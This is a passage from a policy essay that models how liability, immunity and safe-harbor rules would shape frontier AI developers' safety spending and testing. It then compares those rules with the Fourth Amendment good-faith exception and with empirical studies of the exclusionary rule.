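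Raising the threshold doesn't always help either. At $1 billion, the poorer developer ignores the offer and is no more careful than before, because its total cost without immunity is only $0.85 billion. The solvent developer, which was already careful, accepts and cuts its safety spending from $1.15 billion to $1 billion, so its risk rises to 0.7 percent. If the threshold is between $1.15 billion and $1.65 billion, the solvent developer would instead raise its spending to escape liability, which is more safety than the harm justifies in this example.

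A good-faith defense can also lower the testing threshold without anyone amending the law. Suppose the rule requires $800 million of testing, but a developer gets a legal opinion that a $500 million program satisfies it. If courts accept the opinion as grounds for a reasonable belief in compliance, both developers stop at $500 million and the risk is 1.8 percent. That is still lower than the poorer developer's risk under ordinary liability, but more than three times the solvent developer's.

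A rebuttable presumption, unlike full immunity, leaves victims some chance of winning, but no presumption set at the $800 million threshold both attracts the poorer developer and keeps the solvent one spending more than the threshold. Suppose that compliance reduces the victims' chance of winning from certainty to 80 percent. The solvent developer then acts as if L = 80 and spends $1.04 billion, so most of its incentive survives. The poorer developer would gain too little protection to justify complying, so it stays at $350 million. It would comply only if the presumption cut the victims' chance of winning below about 23 percent. But once that chance falls below about half, the solvent developer spends only $800 million, as it would under full immunity.

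### Requiring care without granting immunity

Legislators could instead require both developers to spend at least $800 million and leave them fully liable. The solvent developer would still spend $1.15 billion, and the poorer one would have to raise its spending to the minimum. Their risks would be 0.5 percent and 1.0 percent respectively, neither higher than under immunity at the same threshold.

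| Rule | Solvent developer: spending and risk | Developer with $20 billion: spending and risk |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $1.15 billion, 0.5% | $0.35 billion, 2.5% |
| Immunity at $0.2 billion | $0.20 billion, 3.4% | $0.20 billion, 3.4% |
| Immunity at $0.8 billion, with courts accepting $0.5 billion | $0.50 billion, 1.8% | $0.50 billion, 1.8% |
| Immunity at $0.8 billion | $0.80 billion, 1.0% | $0.80 billion, 1.0% |
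| Immunity at $1.0 billion | $1.00 billion, 0.7% | $0.35 billion, 2.5% |
| Required spending of $0.8 billion, with strict liability | $1.15 billion, 0.5% | $0.80 billion, 1.0% |

The main result of *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) is that combining regulation with liability has advantages over using either alone. A regulator cannot tell exactly how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them. Companies know more about their own risks but may escape paying for the harm they cause, because they lack the money or because nobody sues. When companies face both regulation and liability, the standard forces the least careful to take some precautions, and the threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous ones to take more care than the standard requires.

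Shavell's 1983 draft, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a numerical example in which each party could cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, and only that party knows how much. If regulation is the only control, the best standard requires each party to spend $86.12 on care. If victims can also sue, with a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit and $80,000 in assets per party, the best standard falls to $70. It then affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the rest already spend more than that standard requires to avoid liability.

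Regulators can set a low standard of care if they expect the threat of lawsuits to make dangerous companies exceed it. If legislators then grant immunity for meeting that standard, those companies will reduce their care to the minimum it requires. By this reasoning, a safe-harbor standard should be at least as strict as a regulation that had to work without liability.

In the same example, immunity would change nothing if parties had assets of only $60,000 and faced a 50 percent chance of a lawsuit. Liability is then so weak that the best standard is again $86.12, and no party does more than the standard requires. AI catastrophes may resemble this case more than ordinary accidents do, since the losses could exceed a developer's assets and victims of a cyberattack might never learn which model the attacker used. Lawsuits would have more influence where harms are smaller and easily traced.

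A mandate also needs a penalty large enough to enforce it. Raising the poorer developer's spending from $350 million to $800 million increases its total expected cost by about $155 million, so it will ignore the mandate unless it expects to pay at least that much for a violation. California's safety law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The safe harbor gets the developer to spend the same $800 million without any penalty, because the liability protection it offers is worth slightly more to the developer than the added cost.

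Legislators might offer immunity only to developers with few assets. Companies would then have a reason to keep their assets out of the entity that develops risky models, for example by putting those models in a separate subsidiary. Shavell discusses the opposite approach of extending liability to a parent company or another party that has assets and can control the injurer. Legislators could also require minimum assets or liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such requirements can also keep out companies whose activities would have been worthwhile.

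The analysis so far treats safety spending as a single quantity that the law can measure. In practice there are many kinds of precaution, and Shavell shows that negligence gives an injurer a reason to take only those that courts include in the standard. In his example, a driver keeps to the speed limit but seldom looks in the rearview mirror, because no court could find out how often the driver looked. A safe harbor based on a published list of tests would have the same weakness. If half of the required $800 million went to documents that prevented nothing, the risk would be 2.2 percent, only slightly below the 2.5 percent that the poorer developer leaves with no safe harbor.

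### Honest mistakes

The case for a good-faith defense depends on companies that try to comply and fail. Suppose each developer spends the required $800 million, but a software error has a 10 percent chance of silently skipping some of the tests. The error, which a final check would catch, leaves only as much safety as $500 million would have bought and raises the risk from 1.0 percent to 1.8 percent.

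The check is worth about $83 million to society, because in one case out of ten it prevents an increase of roughly 0.83 percentage points in the chance of a $100 billion loss. If immunity requires actual compliance, the solvent developer would pay up to $184 million for the check. With an undetected error, it would lose its immunity and bear the entire 1.8 percent risk, including the part the check could not have removed. The developer with $20 billion would pay only about $37 million.

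If the check costs $50 million, it is worth running, and a solvent developer will run it if it must actually comply, but not if courts excuse every honest error. If the check costs $150 million, it is not worth the money, but a solvent developer that must actually comply will still run it to protect its immunity. Excusing the error at that price saves money and loses little safety.

An objective good-faith standard could produce the right result at both prices. Courts would uphold immunity for the error only if a reasonable company would also have skipped the check. So the prediction that penalizing a reasonable mistake prevents nothing holds only if judges can identify which checks were worth their cost. A subjective standard would leave developers with no legal reason to run even the $50 million check. The poorer developer would not run it under any version of the defense, because it would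 rather risk losing its immunity.

### When nobody knows what the law requires

The analysis so far assumes that courts apply a known standard. Frontier developers face a much vaguer one, since few courts have considered what reasonable care in AI development means. A rational company may respond by slightly raising or slightly lowering its care. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, trace this result to work by Craswell and Calfee in 1986.

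Both responses appear in the example when the solvent developer is unsure which of two standards a court will apply. If it thinks a court is equally likely to require spending of $1.05 billion or $1.25 billion, it spends $1.25 billion, because the additional $200 million removes a 50 percent chance of liability for the entire loss. If the two possibilities are instead $0.3 billion and $2 billion, which have the same average, meeting the higher standard costs too much. The developer then accepts a 50 percent chance of losing in court and behaves as if L = 50. It spends $0.8 billion, which leaves a risk of 1.0 percent.

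Mild uncertainty therefore makes this solvent developer too careful, while severe uncertainty makes it careless. Under severe uncertainty, its risk is already the same as under the safe harbor at $800 million, so adding that safe harbor would leave the risk unchanged, though victims would lose their 50 percent chance of compensation. A legislator who assumed that negligence law works perfectly would instead expect the safe harbor to double the developer's risk.

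A more demanding safe harbor would do better. Under severe uncertainty, the solvent developer's total expected cost is about $1.3 billion, so it would be better off spending $1.15 billion in return for guaranteed immunity. Its risk would then fall from 1.0 percent to 0.5 percent. Baker and Raskolnikov similarly note that large, well-advised corporations are sometimes willing to accept less advantageous rules if the rules are clear. Legislators can therefore ask for substantial safety work in exchange for certainty, though SB 3444 offered it in exchange for a protocol that developers write themselves.

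Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that negligence alone is inefficient when its standard is uncertain, and that adding safety regulation can correct this. They also found that the regulation should require less than if it were used alone, which is close to Shavell's conclusion. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on that paper, treat the claim about negligence as a conjecture and set out to complete the argument.

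### Whether a developer should look for danger

A developer also decides how much to investigate a model before releasing it. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous flaw, and a $20 million test reveals whether a particular model has it. A flawed model has a 5 percent chance of causing a $20 billion loss. Repairing the flaw costs $200 million and removes the danger.

Under strict liability, a developer that releases the model untested faces an expected loss of 0.10 × 0.05 × $20 billion, or $100 million. Repairing the model without testing costs $200 million. Testing the model and repairing it only if it is flawed has an expected cost of $20 million + 0.10 × $200 million, or $40 million. The developer therefore runs the test, which saves an expected $60 million compared with releasing the model untested.

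Now suppose the developer has a complete defense if it did not know about the flaw. If it runs the test and finds the flaw, it loses the defense and must choose between a $200 million repair and an expected liability of 0.05 × $20 billion, or $1 billion. It would choose the repair, so testing costs $40 million on average. Not testing costs nothing, so the developer does not test. For very large disasters, SB 3444 would have created much the same incentive by protecting developers that were unaware of a danger.

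Even a free test would cost the developer $20 million on average, because one time in ten it would lead to a repair that the company could otherwise have avoided. Few developers with this defense would accept free evaluations from a government unless it also made evaluation a condition of the defense.

Courts can restore the incentive by asking whether the developer should have run the test. Let q be the probability that victims of an untested, flawed model would win on this argument. Leaving the model untested then costs the developer q × $100 million, while testing costs $40 million, so the developer tests if q is above 40 percent. Victims would have to persuade a court that a careful company would have known about the test and used it, which may be hard if companies in the industry customarily skip it.

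Limited assets make the problem worse. A developer with $12 billion in assets can lose at most that amount, so the expected cost of releasing an untested model falls to q × $60 million, and q must exceed two thirds for the threat of damages to make it test. If the developer has less than $8 billion, that threat will not make it test under any of these rules, including strict liability.

These examples follow Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). According to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014), Shavell found that strict liability leads injurers to learn the right amount about their risks, but that the effect of a negligence rule depends on how courts treat ignorance. Under what Shavell calls "complete" negligence, reasonable care includes becoming informed, and an injurer that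 fails to do so is liable however careful it was otherwise. Under an "actual information" rule, courts ask only whether the injurer took proper care given what it knew.

An actual-information rule does not always discourage testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that, for risk-neutral companies, the result depends on whether informed companies spend more on care, on average, than uninformed ones must. Suppose the repair costs $80 million instead of $200 million. A reasonable developer that has not tested should now repair every model, because $80 million is less than the $100 million expected loss. Testing and repairing only flawed models would cost $28 million, so the developer tests to avoid unnecessary repairs. A court or regulator could therefore encourage testing by requiring expensive precautions for any model that a developer has chosen not to examine. A defense available to anyone who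 was not reckless would remove that incentive.

A duty to test can also lead to too much testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report that Kaplow and Shavell found this in 1992. An informed injurer that meets the negligence standard does not pay for the accidents that remain, so a test can be worth more to the injurer than to society. If the earlier $200 million repair left a 1 percent chance of the $20 billion loss, the test would be worth at most $60 million to society, but a developer that would be liable without the test would pay up to $80 million for it. Overspending of this kind seems a smaller danger for frontier AI than ignorance, since one developer's test can also reveal flaws in other companies' models. Liability insurance complicates the result, because an insured company may prefer not to know its risk.

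### How much activity takes place

A developer that takes reasonable care may still release too many models. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) extended the analysis of how carefully people act to include the benefits they get from acting. Under negligence, an injurer that takes due care does not pay for the remaining harm, so it ignores that harm when deciding whether to act.

In the spending example, a solvent developer under strict liability releases a model only if it expects the model to earn more than $1.65 billion, the full cost of safety and expected accidents. This threshold falls to $1.15 billion under negligence, and to $800 million if spending that much on safety earns immunity, although the model's full cost is then $1.8 billion. With that immunity, the developer would release a model expected to earn $1 billion, leaving society $800 million worse off if the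 model's earnings equaled its total benefits.

The safe harbor has much less effect on how many models the poorer developer releases. Under strict liability, that company already releases a model if it expects to earn at least $0.85 billion, although the model's full cost is $2.85 billion when the company spends $350 million on safety. Immunity lowers the earnings threshold only to $0.8 billion and makes each model safer.

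Shavell notes that safety regulation doesn't solve this problem either, because a company that obeys the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it causes. Judging each model's risk separately can therefore be misleading. If immunity doubled both a solvent developer's risk per release and its number of releases, expected accidents would quadruple.

Dean Ball, who proposed immunity for certified developers, worries about the opposite error, that liability will drive out a technology worth far more to the public than to its seller. In the model, if a system earns its developer $1 billion but gives users another $3 billion in benefits, strict liability would block a release that society should want. Immunity would allow the release, but a subsidy could do the same without weakening the incentive to take care. To defend immunity on this ground, supporters need evidence that developers capture only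 a small part of the value they create and that the public benefits are large compared with the additional risk.

Immunity also affects how much care potential victims take. In Shavell's basic model, victims under strict liability expect full compensation and so have no financial reason to protect themselves. If the developer is immune, a bank that fears AI-assisted hacking has more reason to improve its own security. This effect matters for cyberattacks and fraud, but people near a chemical attack can do little to prevent it.

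### Mistaken beliefs and unknown risks

These results assume that the developer knows the risk, but developers may be too optimistic. If the solvent developer thinks an accident is half as likely as it really is, it behaves under strict liability as if L = 50 and spends $0.8 billion. Under negligence it would still spend $1.15 billion, because a court sets the standard and meeting it costs less than the liability the developer expects otherwise. More generally, Franzoni (2021), in *Efficient liability law when parties genuinely disagree*, explains that care follows the injurer's beliefs about the risk under strict liability and the victim's under negligence. But when the injurer is more optimistic than the victim, Franzoni finds that the best rule is strict liability with damages larger than the harm.

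None of these rules works on an extremely optimistic developer. A developer that thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size expects to lose only $0.5 billion by taking no precautions. It would spend nothing under strict liability, ignore a negligence standard of $1.15 billion, and turn down immunity that required $800 million of safety work. Legislators would have to mandate precautions for such a company, because an offer of immunity attracts only developers that believe they might need it.

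The examples also leave out the developer's losses from an accident other than damages. Customers might leave, or regulators might close the company. If an accident would cost an otherwise immune developer $20 billion in lost business, the developer would spend at least $350 million whatever the law required. With a safe harbor at $200 million, the risk of an accident would then be 2.5 percent instead of 3.4 percent.

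The hardest parameter to estimate is how quickly safety spending reduces risk. If spending reduced risk twice as fast, so that p(x) = 0.05·e^(−x/0.25), the solvent developer would spend $0.75 billion under strict liability and leave a risk of 0.25 percent. Offering immunity for spending $0.8 billion would raise its spending slightly and reduce the risk to 0.20 percent. The developer with $20 billion would decline immunity and leave its spending unchanged, because its total cost under ordinary liability would be only $0.6 billion. At the slower rate assumed earlier, the same law made the solvent developer more dangerous and the poorer one safer.

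## How courts built the good-faith exception in search law

Since 1984, American judges in search cases have argued about whether penalizing an honest mistake prevents anything. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may grant one only on probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the evidence is there. The good-faith exception to the exclusionary rule first applied to officers who had trusted a judge. Over the next 27 years, the Supreme Court extended it to mistakes by legislators, court clerks, appellate judges and, in one case, the police themselves.

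### Trusting a judge's warrant

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Leon* (1984) began with a drug investigation in Burbank, California. In August 1981 an informant of unproven reliability told an officer that two people were selling cocaine and methaqualone, a sedative, from their home. Officers watched that house and two other residences and saw visitors leave with small packages. Officer Cyril Rombach then applied for a search warrant. Several prosecutors reviewed the application before a judge signed the warrant, and officers found large quantities of drugs. A federal trial judge later ruled that the application had not shown probable cause, because the tip was close to stale and much of what the officers had seen was as consistent with innocence as with guilt. The trial judge had no doubt that Rombach had acted in good faith, but excluded part of the evidence anyway.

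The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Byron White's majority opinion treats exclusion as a remedy that judges created to deter future violations, so courts should use it only when the deterrent benefit outweighs the harm of keeping reliable evidence from juries and letting some guilty people go free. White thought the benefit was negligible when an officer had reasonably relied on a warrant. He reasoned that officers cannot be expected to overrule a judge on probable cause, and that once they have the warrant there is "literally nothing more the policeman can do" to comply. Excluding evidence because of the judge's mistake would not make judges more careful either, because they have no stake in whether a prosecution succeeds.

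The test is objective, so Rombach's sincerity would not have been enough if a well-trained officer would have known better. The Court also named four situations in which judges should still exclude evidence:

- The officer misled the judge with statements that the officer knew were false or made with reckless disregard for the truth.
- The judge abandoned any neutral role.
- The application contained so little evidence that no reasonable officer could have believed it was sufficient.
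- The warrant had an obvious defect, such as failing to identify the place to be searched.

Officers also cannot claim good-faith reliance on a judge for a search the judge never approved. In the 2025 case *United States v. Joshua Ray*, Navy investigators searched a sailor's phone that their warrant did not cover. The federal appeals court refused to apply the exception because nothing was wrong with the warrant itself.

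Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *Leon*, argued that the majority had focused on individual officers, when exclusion works mainly on police departments, which train officers and set procedures to avoid losing evidence. Under the exception, he warned, a department could teach its officers that a signed warrant is all they need, and ignorance of the law would become an advantage. Justice John Paul Stevens, dissenting separately, worried that the exception would encourage weak warrant applications. Before *Leon*, an officer with thin evidence had a reason to gather more before seeing a judge. Afterward, the officer could submit the application and hope the judge signed it.

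Both dissents concern what happens before a judge signs the warrant. White's claim that an officer can do nothing more is persuasive only about the period after the signing, when the officer has already done the careful work or neglected it.

Courts applying the exception ask what a well-trained officer would have known, so an officer who skipped the training gains nothing. In a later case about mistakes of law, *Heien v. North Carolina* (2014), the Supreme Court said that officers gain no advantage from a sloppy study of the laws they enforce. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the exception rewards ignorance, but it is weaker if courts measure good training by what most departments do, because the standard then falls when every department trains less. If courts judged AI developers' testing by industry custom, developers would likewise face a lower standard when the whole industry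 tested less.

### From judges to careless record-keepers

In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the police had searched without a warrant under a state statute that a court later held unconstitutional. The Supreme Court applied the exception. It reasoned that legislators write broad programs, do not pursue particular suspects, and would hardly notice the loss of evidence in one trial, and that the courts' power to strike down statutes was enough to deter them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who had joined the majority in *Leon*, dissented. She argued that the decision gave unconstitutional laws a grace period in which the police could use them to win convictions, and that this gave legislators a reason to pass such laws.

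In *Arizona v. Evans* (1995), police relied on a computer record of a warrant that a court had already withdrawn. A court employee had apparently failed to tell them, and the Supreme Court again allowed the evidence. In *Davis v. United States* (2011), officers had followed a binding appellate precedent that the Supreme Court later overturned. The majority in the D.C. Court of Appeals' *United States v. Wells* (2025) concluded that the officers in these cases were blameless because they had relied on someone outside law enforcement, and that losing the evidence would not have affected that person.

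*Herring v. United States* (2009) departs from this pattern. The facts were nearly the same as in *Evans*, except that a law enforcement employee had failed to update the warrant records. Months later, an officer from another county made an arrest based on the outdated record. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence even though it assumed that the police had been negligent.

The Court's explanation in *Herring* mattered more than the result. The Court said exclusion serves to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and sometimes "recurring or systemic negligence". The issue in *Leon* was whether an officer had reasonably relied on a judge, but the language in *Herring* would excuse a careless officer who relied on nobody, provided the carelessness was ordinary and isolated.

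Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's dissent in *Herring* drew on tort law, where liability for negligence gives people a reason to take more care. She saw no reason to doubt that the risk of losing evidence would similarly lead police managers to keep their databases accurate. The majority could accept this and still reject exclusion, because it required misconduct to be deliberate enough for exclusion to deter it and culpable enough for the deterrence to be "worth the price paid by the justice system". On that view, a penalty might well prevent some careless errors, but too few to justify losing good evidence. The majority's argument is therefore much weaker where the penalty does less harm to society.

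In *Culpability, Deterrence, and the Exclusionary Rule* (2013), law professor Kit Kinports questions whether the deterrent value of excluding evidence depends on how blameworthy the individual officer was. Her doubt seems justified for mistakes that a department could prevent. A clerk who forgets to delete a warrant is barely blameworthy, yet a weekly comparison of the police and court databases would catch the error, and only the department can order one.

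Lower courts disagree about how broadly to read *Herring*. A federal appeals court in Boston wrote in 2023 that a broad reading would "swallow, in a single gulp, the warrant requirement itself". It and several other courts excuse police negligence only when the error was far removed from the search. Wisconsin's highest court read the cases more broadly in 2021, allowing cell-phone evidence because the officer had been negligent at worst.

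The two readings of *Herring* would produce different safe harbors. A broad reading would protect the developer whose software error silently skipped half of its required tests, unless the same kind of error kept happening. A narrow reading would deny protection because the developer's own error led directly to the release of a model that had not been fully tested. *Leon* would also deny it, because no neutral party had told the developer that the tests were complete. A statute that said only that developers are protected if they act "in good faith" would leave judges to choose among these rules.

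### An agency that relied on its own regulations

Brennan predicted in 1984 that the Court would have to decide whether to excuse officers who searched without a warrant, solely on their own judgment. *Wells* raised a version of that question about a whole agency. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA) supervises people in Washington, D.C., who are on probation, parole or supervised release. Its regulations let its officers order "electronic monitoring" as a sanction without asking a judge or the Parole Commission, the body that sets the conditions of release. From 2003 the monitoring included GPS ankle devices, which the agency put on tens of thousands of people over the years. It gave the city's police direct access to the location data.

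An officer ordered a GPS monitor for Damairzio Wells in the spring of 2023 after a positive marijuana test, and another in June after urine samples that the agency called "bogus" because they were too hot. In July a woman reported an armed robbery. The police checked the time and place against the agency's database, found that Wells had been there, and recovered some of the stolen property. Later that year the D.C. Court of Appeals ruled in another case that the agency had never had the authority to order GPS monitoring on its own. The government accepted that the monitoring of Wells was therefore unconstitutional, but argued that the evidence should not be excluded because the agency had reasonably believed it had that authority.

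The court rejected that argument by two votes to one. Judge Joshua Deahl accepted that the officer had simply followed agency policy, so the issue was whether excluding the evidence could influence the agency, and he thought it could. A judge or legislator has little at stake in a prosecution, but this agency worked closely with the police and promoted its role in fighting violent crime. If a law enforcement agency could protect its searches by first writing a regulation that authorized them, it would have a strong incentive to write aggressive regulations.

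The majority also distinguished between reasonably believing that something is allowed and reasonably acting on that belief. Deahl gave the example of a hiker who thinks she can jump a ten-foot gorge. If she has a 50 percent chance of success, her belief is reasonable, but jumping is reckless when there is a footbridge nearby. The agency also had a safer option, since it could have asked a judge or the Parole Commission first and nothing urgent prevented it from doing so.

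Exclusion was also the only remedy left. Nobody could sue the agency for damages over a constitutional violation because it is federal, and its officers are immune in all but clear-cut cases. Public consultation had produced only one comment on the regulation, which did not mention GPS. After the court ruled against the program, the D.C. Council passed a law authorizing it.

Judge Roy McLeese's dissent contains the best recent defense of the Supreme Court's approach. McLeese read the cases since *Leon* as making exclusion a last resort, meant for misconduct and not for objectively reasonable behavior, whoever the police relied on. *Krull* showed that neutrality was not essential, since legislators are not neutral in the way judges are. The agency also resembled a legislature in that it had written its rules without haste, for a general program, and there was no sign that agencies often wrote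 unconstitutional ones. McLeese denied that the approach would protect everything short of flagrant abuse. He reasoned that a court could apply a stricter standard of reasonableness than it does when deciding whether an officer must pay damages.

McLeese's strongest argument was that an agency determined to test the limits would look at the outcome and do the same again. According to the majority, the program had given law enforcement innumerable benefits, and the decision seemed likely to affect only one other pending case. This criticism is powerful if the agency must choose between its program and no monitoring at all, but the agency could have kept most of the benefits by getting approval first. Even a small expected loss of evidence can therefore lead an agency to seek approval, provided the loss outweighs the burden of asking.

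McLeese conceded that, without the Supreme Court's precedents, there would be "a quite reasonable argument" for deterring officials from relying even reasonably on their own legal views. Doing so might create a zone of safety by making them stay further from the legal line. The dissent rests largely on what a lower court is free to decide, so it offers little guidance on how legislators should write a new rule for AI.

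Federal judges in the same city have declined to follow *Wells*. In *United States v. White* (2026), prosecutors in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wanted to use data from another of the agency's ankle monitors in a case about a fatal robbery. The judge held in April that the search was constitutional because the agency had made a reasonable mistake about its powers under a statute. Even if the search had been unconstitutional, the judge would have applied the good-faith exception for three reasons. First, two appellate judges had agreed with the agency's reading of the law, and Congress had seemed to endorse it. Second, the agency's main purpose was rehabilitation. Third, the agency had relied on the Parole Commission, which had approved electronic monitoring before the agency wrote its own rule.

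The decision is narrower than it looks. The judge called the worry about agencies pushing constitutional limits "legitimate" and left open whether an ordinary police force could rely on its own regulations. The third reason also relies on an outside decision-maker, which *Wells* had found missing. Even *White* would give limited help to a developer that wrote its own safety rules without outside approval.

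### Location data and unsettled law

The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider the exception in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) but did not. The case concerned a geofence warrant, which requires a technology company to identify phones that were near a crime scene. Virginia police had used one to find a man suspected of robbing a credit union of $195,000. The trial judge found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but admitted the evidence because the officers' reliance on it was not objectively unreasonable.

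On June 29 the Supreme Court held that obtaining the location data was a search. It left the validity of the warrant and the good-faith exception to the appeals court, which may "consider anew" the latter. The exception therefore did not change. Justice Samuel Alito complained in dissent that "not one iota" of the majority opinion would affect the outcome. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) likewise predicts that courts will almost certainly apply *Leon* and that Chatrie will gain nothing.

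Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and was receiving more than 11,000 a year by 2020. The Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, held such warrants unconstitutional but let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had relied on the warrants in good faith. Courts can also avoid the constitutional question. The D.C. Circuit (2026) upheld convictions based on cell-phone tracking without deciding whether the warrant was lawful, because the officers had relied on it in good faith.

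Under the good-faith exception, a defendant who proves that a new police technique is unconstitutional may still lose, so defendants have less reason to make the argument and judges have less need to rule on it. A safe harbor could have the same effect on AI law. If a developer is immune because it ran the required tests, an injured family gains nothing by hiring experts to show that the tests were inadequate. Courts would dismiss such cases without deciding what reasonable care in AI development requires, and the standard would stay vague for longer. Legislators could reduce the problem by requiring regular updates to the tests, but they would then rely on officials to find flaws that lawsuits might have revealed.

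### How far the reasoning applies to AI developers

None of these judges was writing about companies, so the cases bear on AI liability only by analogy. Differences between the two fields affect how much of each side's argument still applies.

White's reasoning in *Leon* depends on a decision-maker with no stake in the search. A developer that follows a protocol it wrote itself, as SB 3444 would have allowed, is much closer to the agency in *Wells*. It also has more time than an officer on the street, since it can delay a release for weeks while someone else checks a doubtful test. That gives it a safer option, like the footbridge available to the hiker in Deahl's analogy.

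Dean Ball's private certifiers would be better than self-approval, but developers would pay them and could choose among them, whereas police do not pay judges. A government evaluator with no fee at stake would be most like the judge in *Leon*. If legislators protected reliance on such an evaluator, they could adopt the Supreme Court's limits almost unchanged. A developer would lose protection if it hid a bad test result, used an evaluator that approved everything, or relied on an approval that no competent engineer would believe. The *Ray* decision suggests another limit, that approval of one model should not cover a substantially different one.

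Damages also penalize those responsible more directly than exclusion does. When a judge excludes evidence, the officer who made the mistake loses no money. The prosecutor has a weaker case, which affects the officer only if supervisors care enough about convictions to change how they train and promote people. A developer pays damages from its own funds, and its managers control the testing budget. Brennan's argument that penalties work through organizations should therefore apply more strongly to companies than to police departments. Even if exclusion turned out to have little effect on the police, liability might still have a large effect on developers. Liability's advantage over exclusion shrinks when the harm exceeds what the developer can pay.

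Exclusion is also an unreliable penalty because it applies only if a search finds evidence and prosecutors bring charges. Most of the people the D.C. agency monitored unlawfully were presumably never charged on the basis of the data, so there was no evidence to exclude. A tort claim arises from an injury and doesn't depend on a prosecution. Victims may struggle to trace a cyberattack to a particular model, but when they succeed, a careless developer is more likely to face a claim than a careless officer is to lose evidence.

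Damages also compensate the injured, which the exclusionary rule does not, and this difference weighs against borrowing the exception. Exclusion helps defendants against whom the police found evidence, many of them guilty, and does nothing for innocent people whose homes the police searched without good reason. The Supreme Court could therefore discard exclusion whenever it expected little deterrence. Even if White was right that penalizing reasonable mistakes prevents nothing, a safe harbor from damages would still take away money that injured people and their families need for medical care, lost wages and funerals. Legislators could answer this objection with a compensation fund.

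Social cost was central to the Court's reasoning, and it is where search law and tort differ most. Excluding evidence deprives a court of useful proof and can leave a crime unpunished. After *Wells*, a defense lawyer in Washington asked a judge to suppress all the evidence in a case about a 14-year-old boy who had been shot nine times, according to D.C. Witness. Damages mostly move money from a developer to its victims, although lawyers and courts consume a large share of it. The majority in *Herring* thought that preventing ordinary negligence did not justify the social cost of excluding evidence, but the social cost of damages is usually lower.

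Supporters of a safe harbor can fairly point out that liability itself harms society. In *Leon* and later cases, the Court warned that penalizing reasonable officers may only make them less willing to do their duty. This part of the Court's argument transfers best to AI because it matches Ball's worry that liability will keep valuable models off the market. It supports limiting liability only for those models, which is narrower than the claim that honest mistakes cannot be deterred.

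Finally, the harms differ in scale. An unlawful search can be frightening and humiliating, but it rarely kills anyone, while the disasters that SB 3444 covered involved at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Greater possible harm justifies spending more on a final check that catches honest errors.

Large harms from AI are also rare, so the leniency in *Herring* is a poor fit for AI developers. Police departments handle many cases, so a court can excuse one lost record and wait to see whether the carelessness recurs, and supervisors can learn when courts exclude evidence. If a model could help someone make a nerve agent, the first isolated mistake might kill thousands of people, and a rule that reserved liability for recurring negligence would apply only after a second disaster. Rarity also weakens the case for relying on liability, because a developer that has never seen a competitor pay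 for a catastrophe may not take the threat of liability seriously.

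## Studies of whether the exclusionary rule deterred police

Justice Harry Blackmun voted for the good-faith exception in *Leon* but warned that the decision rested on untested predictions about the police. If the exception materially changed how well officers complied with the Fourth Amendment, he wrote, "we shall have to reconsider what we have undertaken here". Researchers had already spent years trying to measure the effect of the exclusionary rule itself. That work bears on the exception because, if the threat of losing evidence never made police more careful, excusing their reasonable mistakes would not reduce compliance.

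Most of the early studies compare police work before and after *Mapp v. Ohio*, the 1961 Supreme Court decision that required every state to apply the rule. Federal courts had applied it since 1914, and almost half the states had adopted it on their own. *Mapp* therefore changed the law in some cities and left it largely the same in others.

### Arrests, seizures and warrants after 1961

If police had relied on unlawful searches and *Mapp* stopped those searches, arrests should have fallen for crimes that police usually prove with seized evidence. Oaks (1970), in *Studying the Exclusionary Rule in Search and Seizure*, looked for such a fall in Cincinnati between 1956 and 1967. Arrests and convictions for narcotics and weapons offenses showed no change that seemed related to *Mapp*. Gambling convictions dropped from an average of 771 a year to 308, but police began cutting back on gambling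 raids in 1959, two years before the decision.

Police property records showed much the same pattern. Cincinnati officers seized about as many weapons and narcotics in the eighteen months after *Mapp* as in the eighteen months before. The only hint of a delayed effect was in the recovery of stolen property. The share that Cincinnati police recovered fell gradually every year from 1963 to 1967, while the share in Toronto, where courts had no exclusionary rule, rose.

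Cincinnati was a poor guide to other cities. Canon (1974), in *Is the Exclusionary Rule in Failing Health?*, collected arrest figures from 14 cities where the rule was new in 1961. Boston, Dayton, New Orleans and New York resembled Cincinnati. But in Baltimore, weapons arrests fell from 1,559 in 1960 to 936 in 1961, and arrests for stolen property fell from 488 to 294. Canon also found a significant effect in Buffalo, Philadelphia and perhaps Akron, and mixed results in the other five cities.

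Arrest counts are a crude measure of deterrence because they can fall when a police chief loses interest in gambling and hold steady when officers switch from unlawful searches to lawful ones. Search warrant counts are a better measure of that switch. The political scientist Michael Ban, whose counts Canon reprints, found that Boston police obtained 267 warrants in 1960 and 940 in 1963. In Cincinnati, where Oaks found almost no effect on arrests, the number still rose from 7 to 100, though 100 a year is very few for a city of that size. The counts cannot show whether officers made fewer unlawful searches or only added lawful ones.

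New York's arrest records suggest that the exclusionary rule changed how some officers behaved but led others to change only their accounts of how they found evidence. Columbia law students compared misdemeanor narcotics arrests in the six months from September 1960 with those in the same months a year later. Arrests by the specialized Narcotics Bureau fell from 1,468 to 726. The share in which its officers said they had found the drugs hidden on the suspect, which usually implies a search, fell from 35 percent to 3 percent. The share in which they said the suspect had dropped or thrown the drugs rose from 17 percent to 43 percent. Lawyers called this "dropsy" testimony. It helped officers avoid the rule because an officer who picks drugs up off the ground has not searched anyone.

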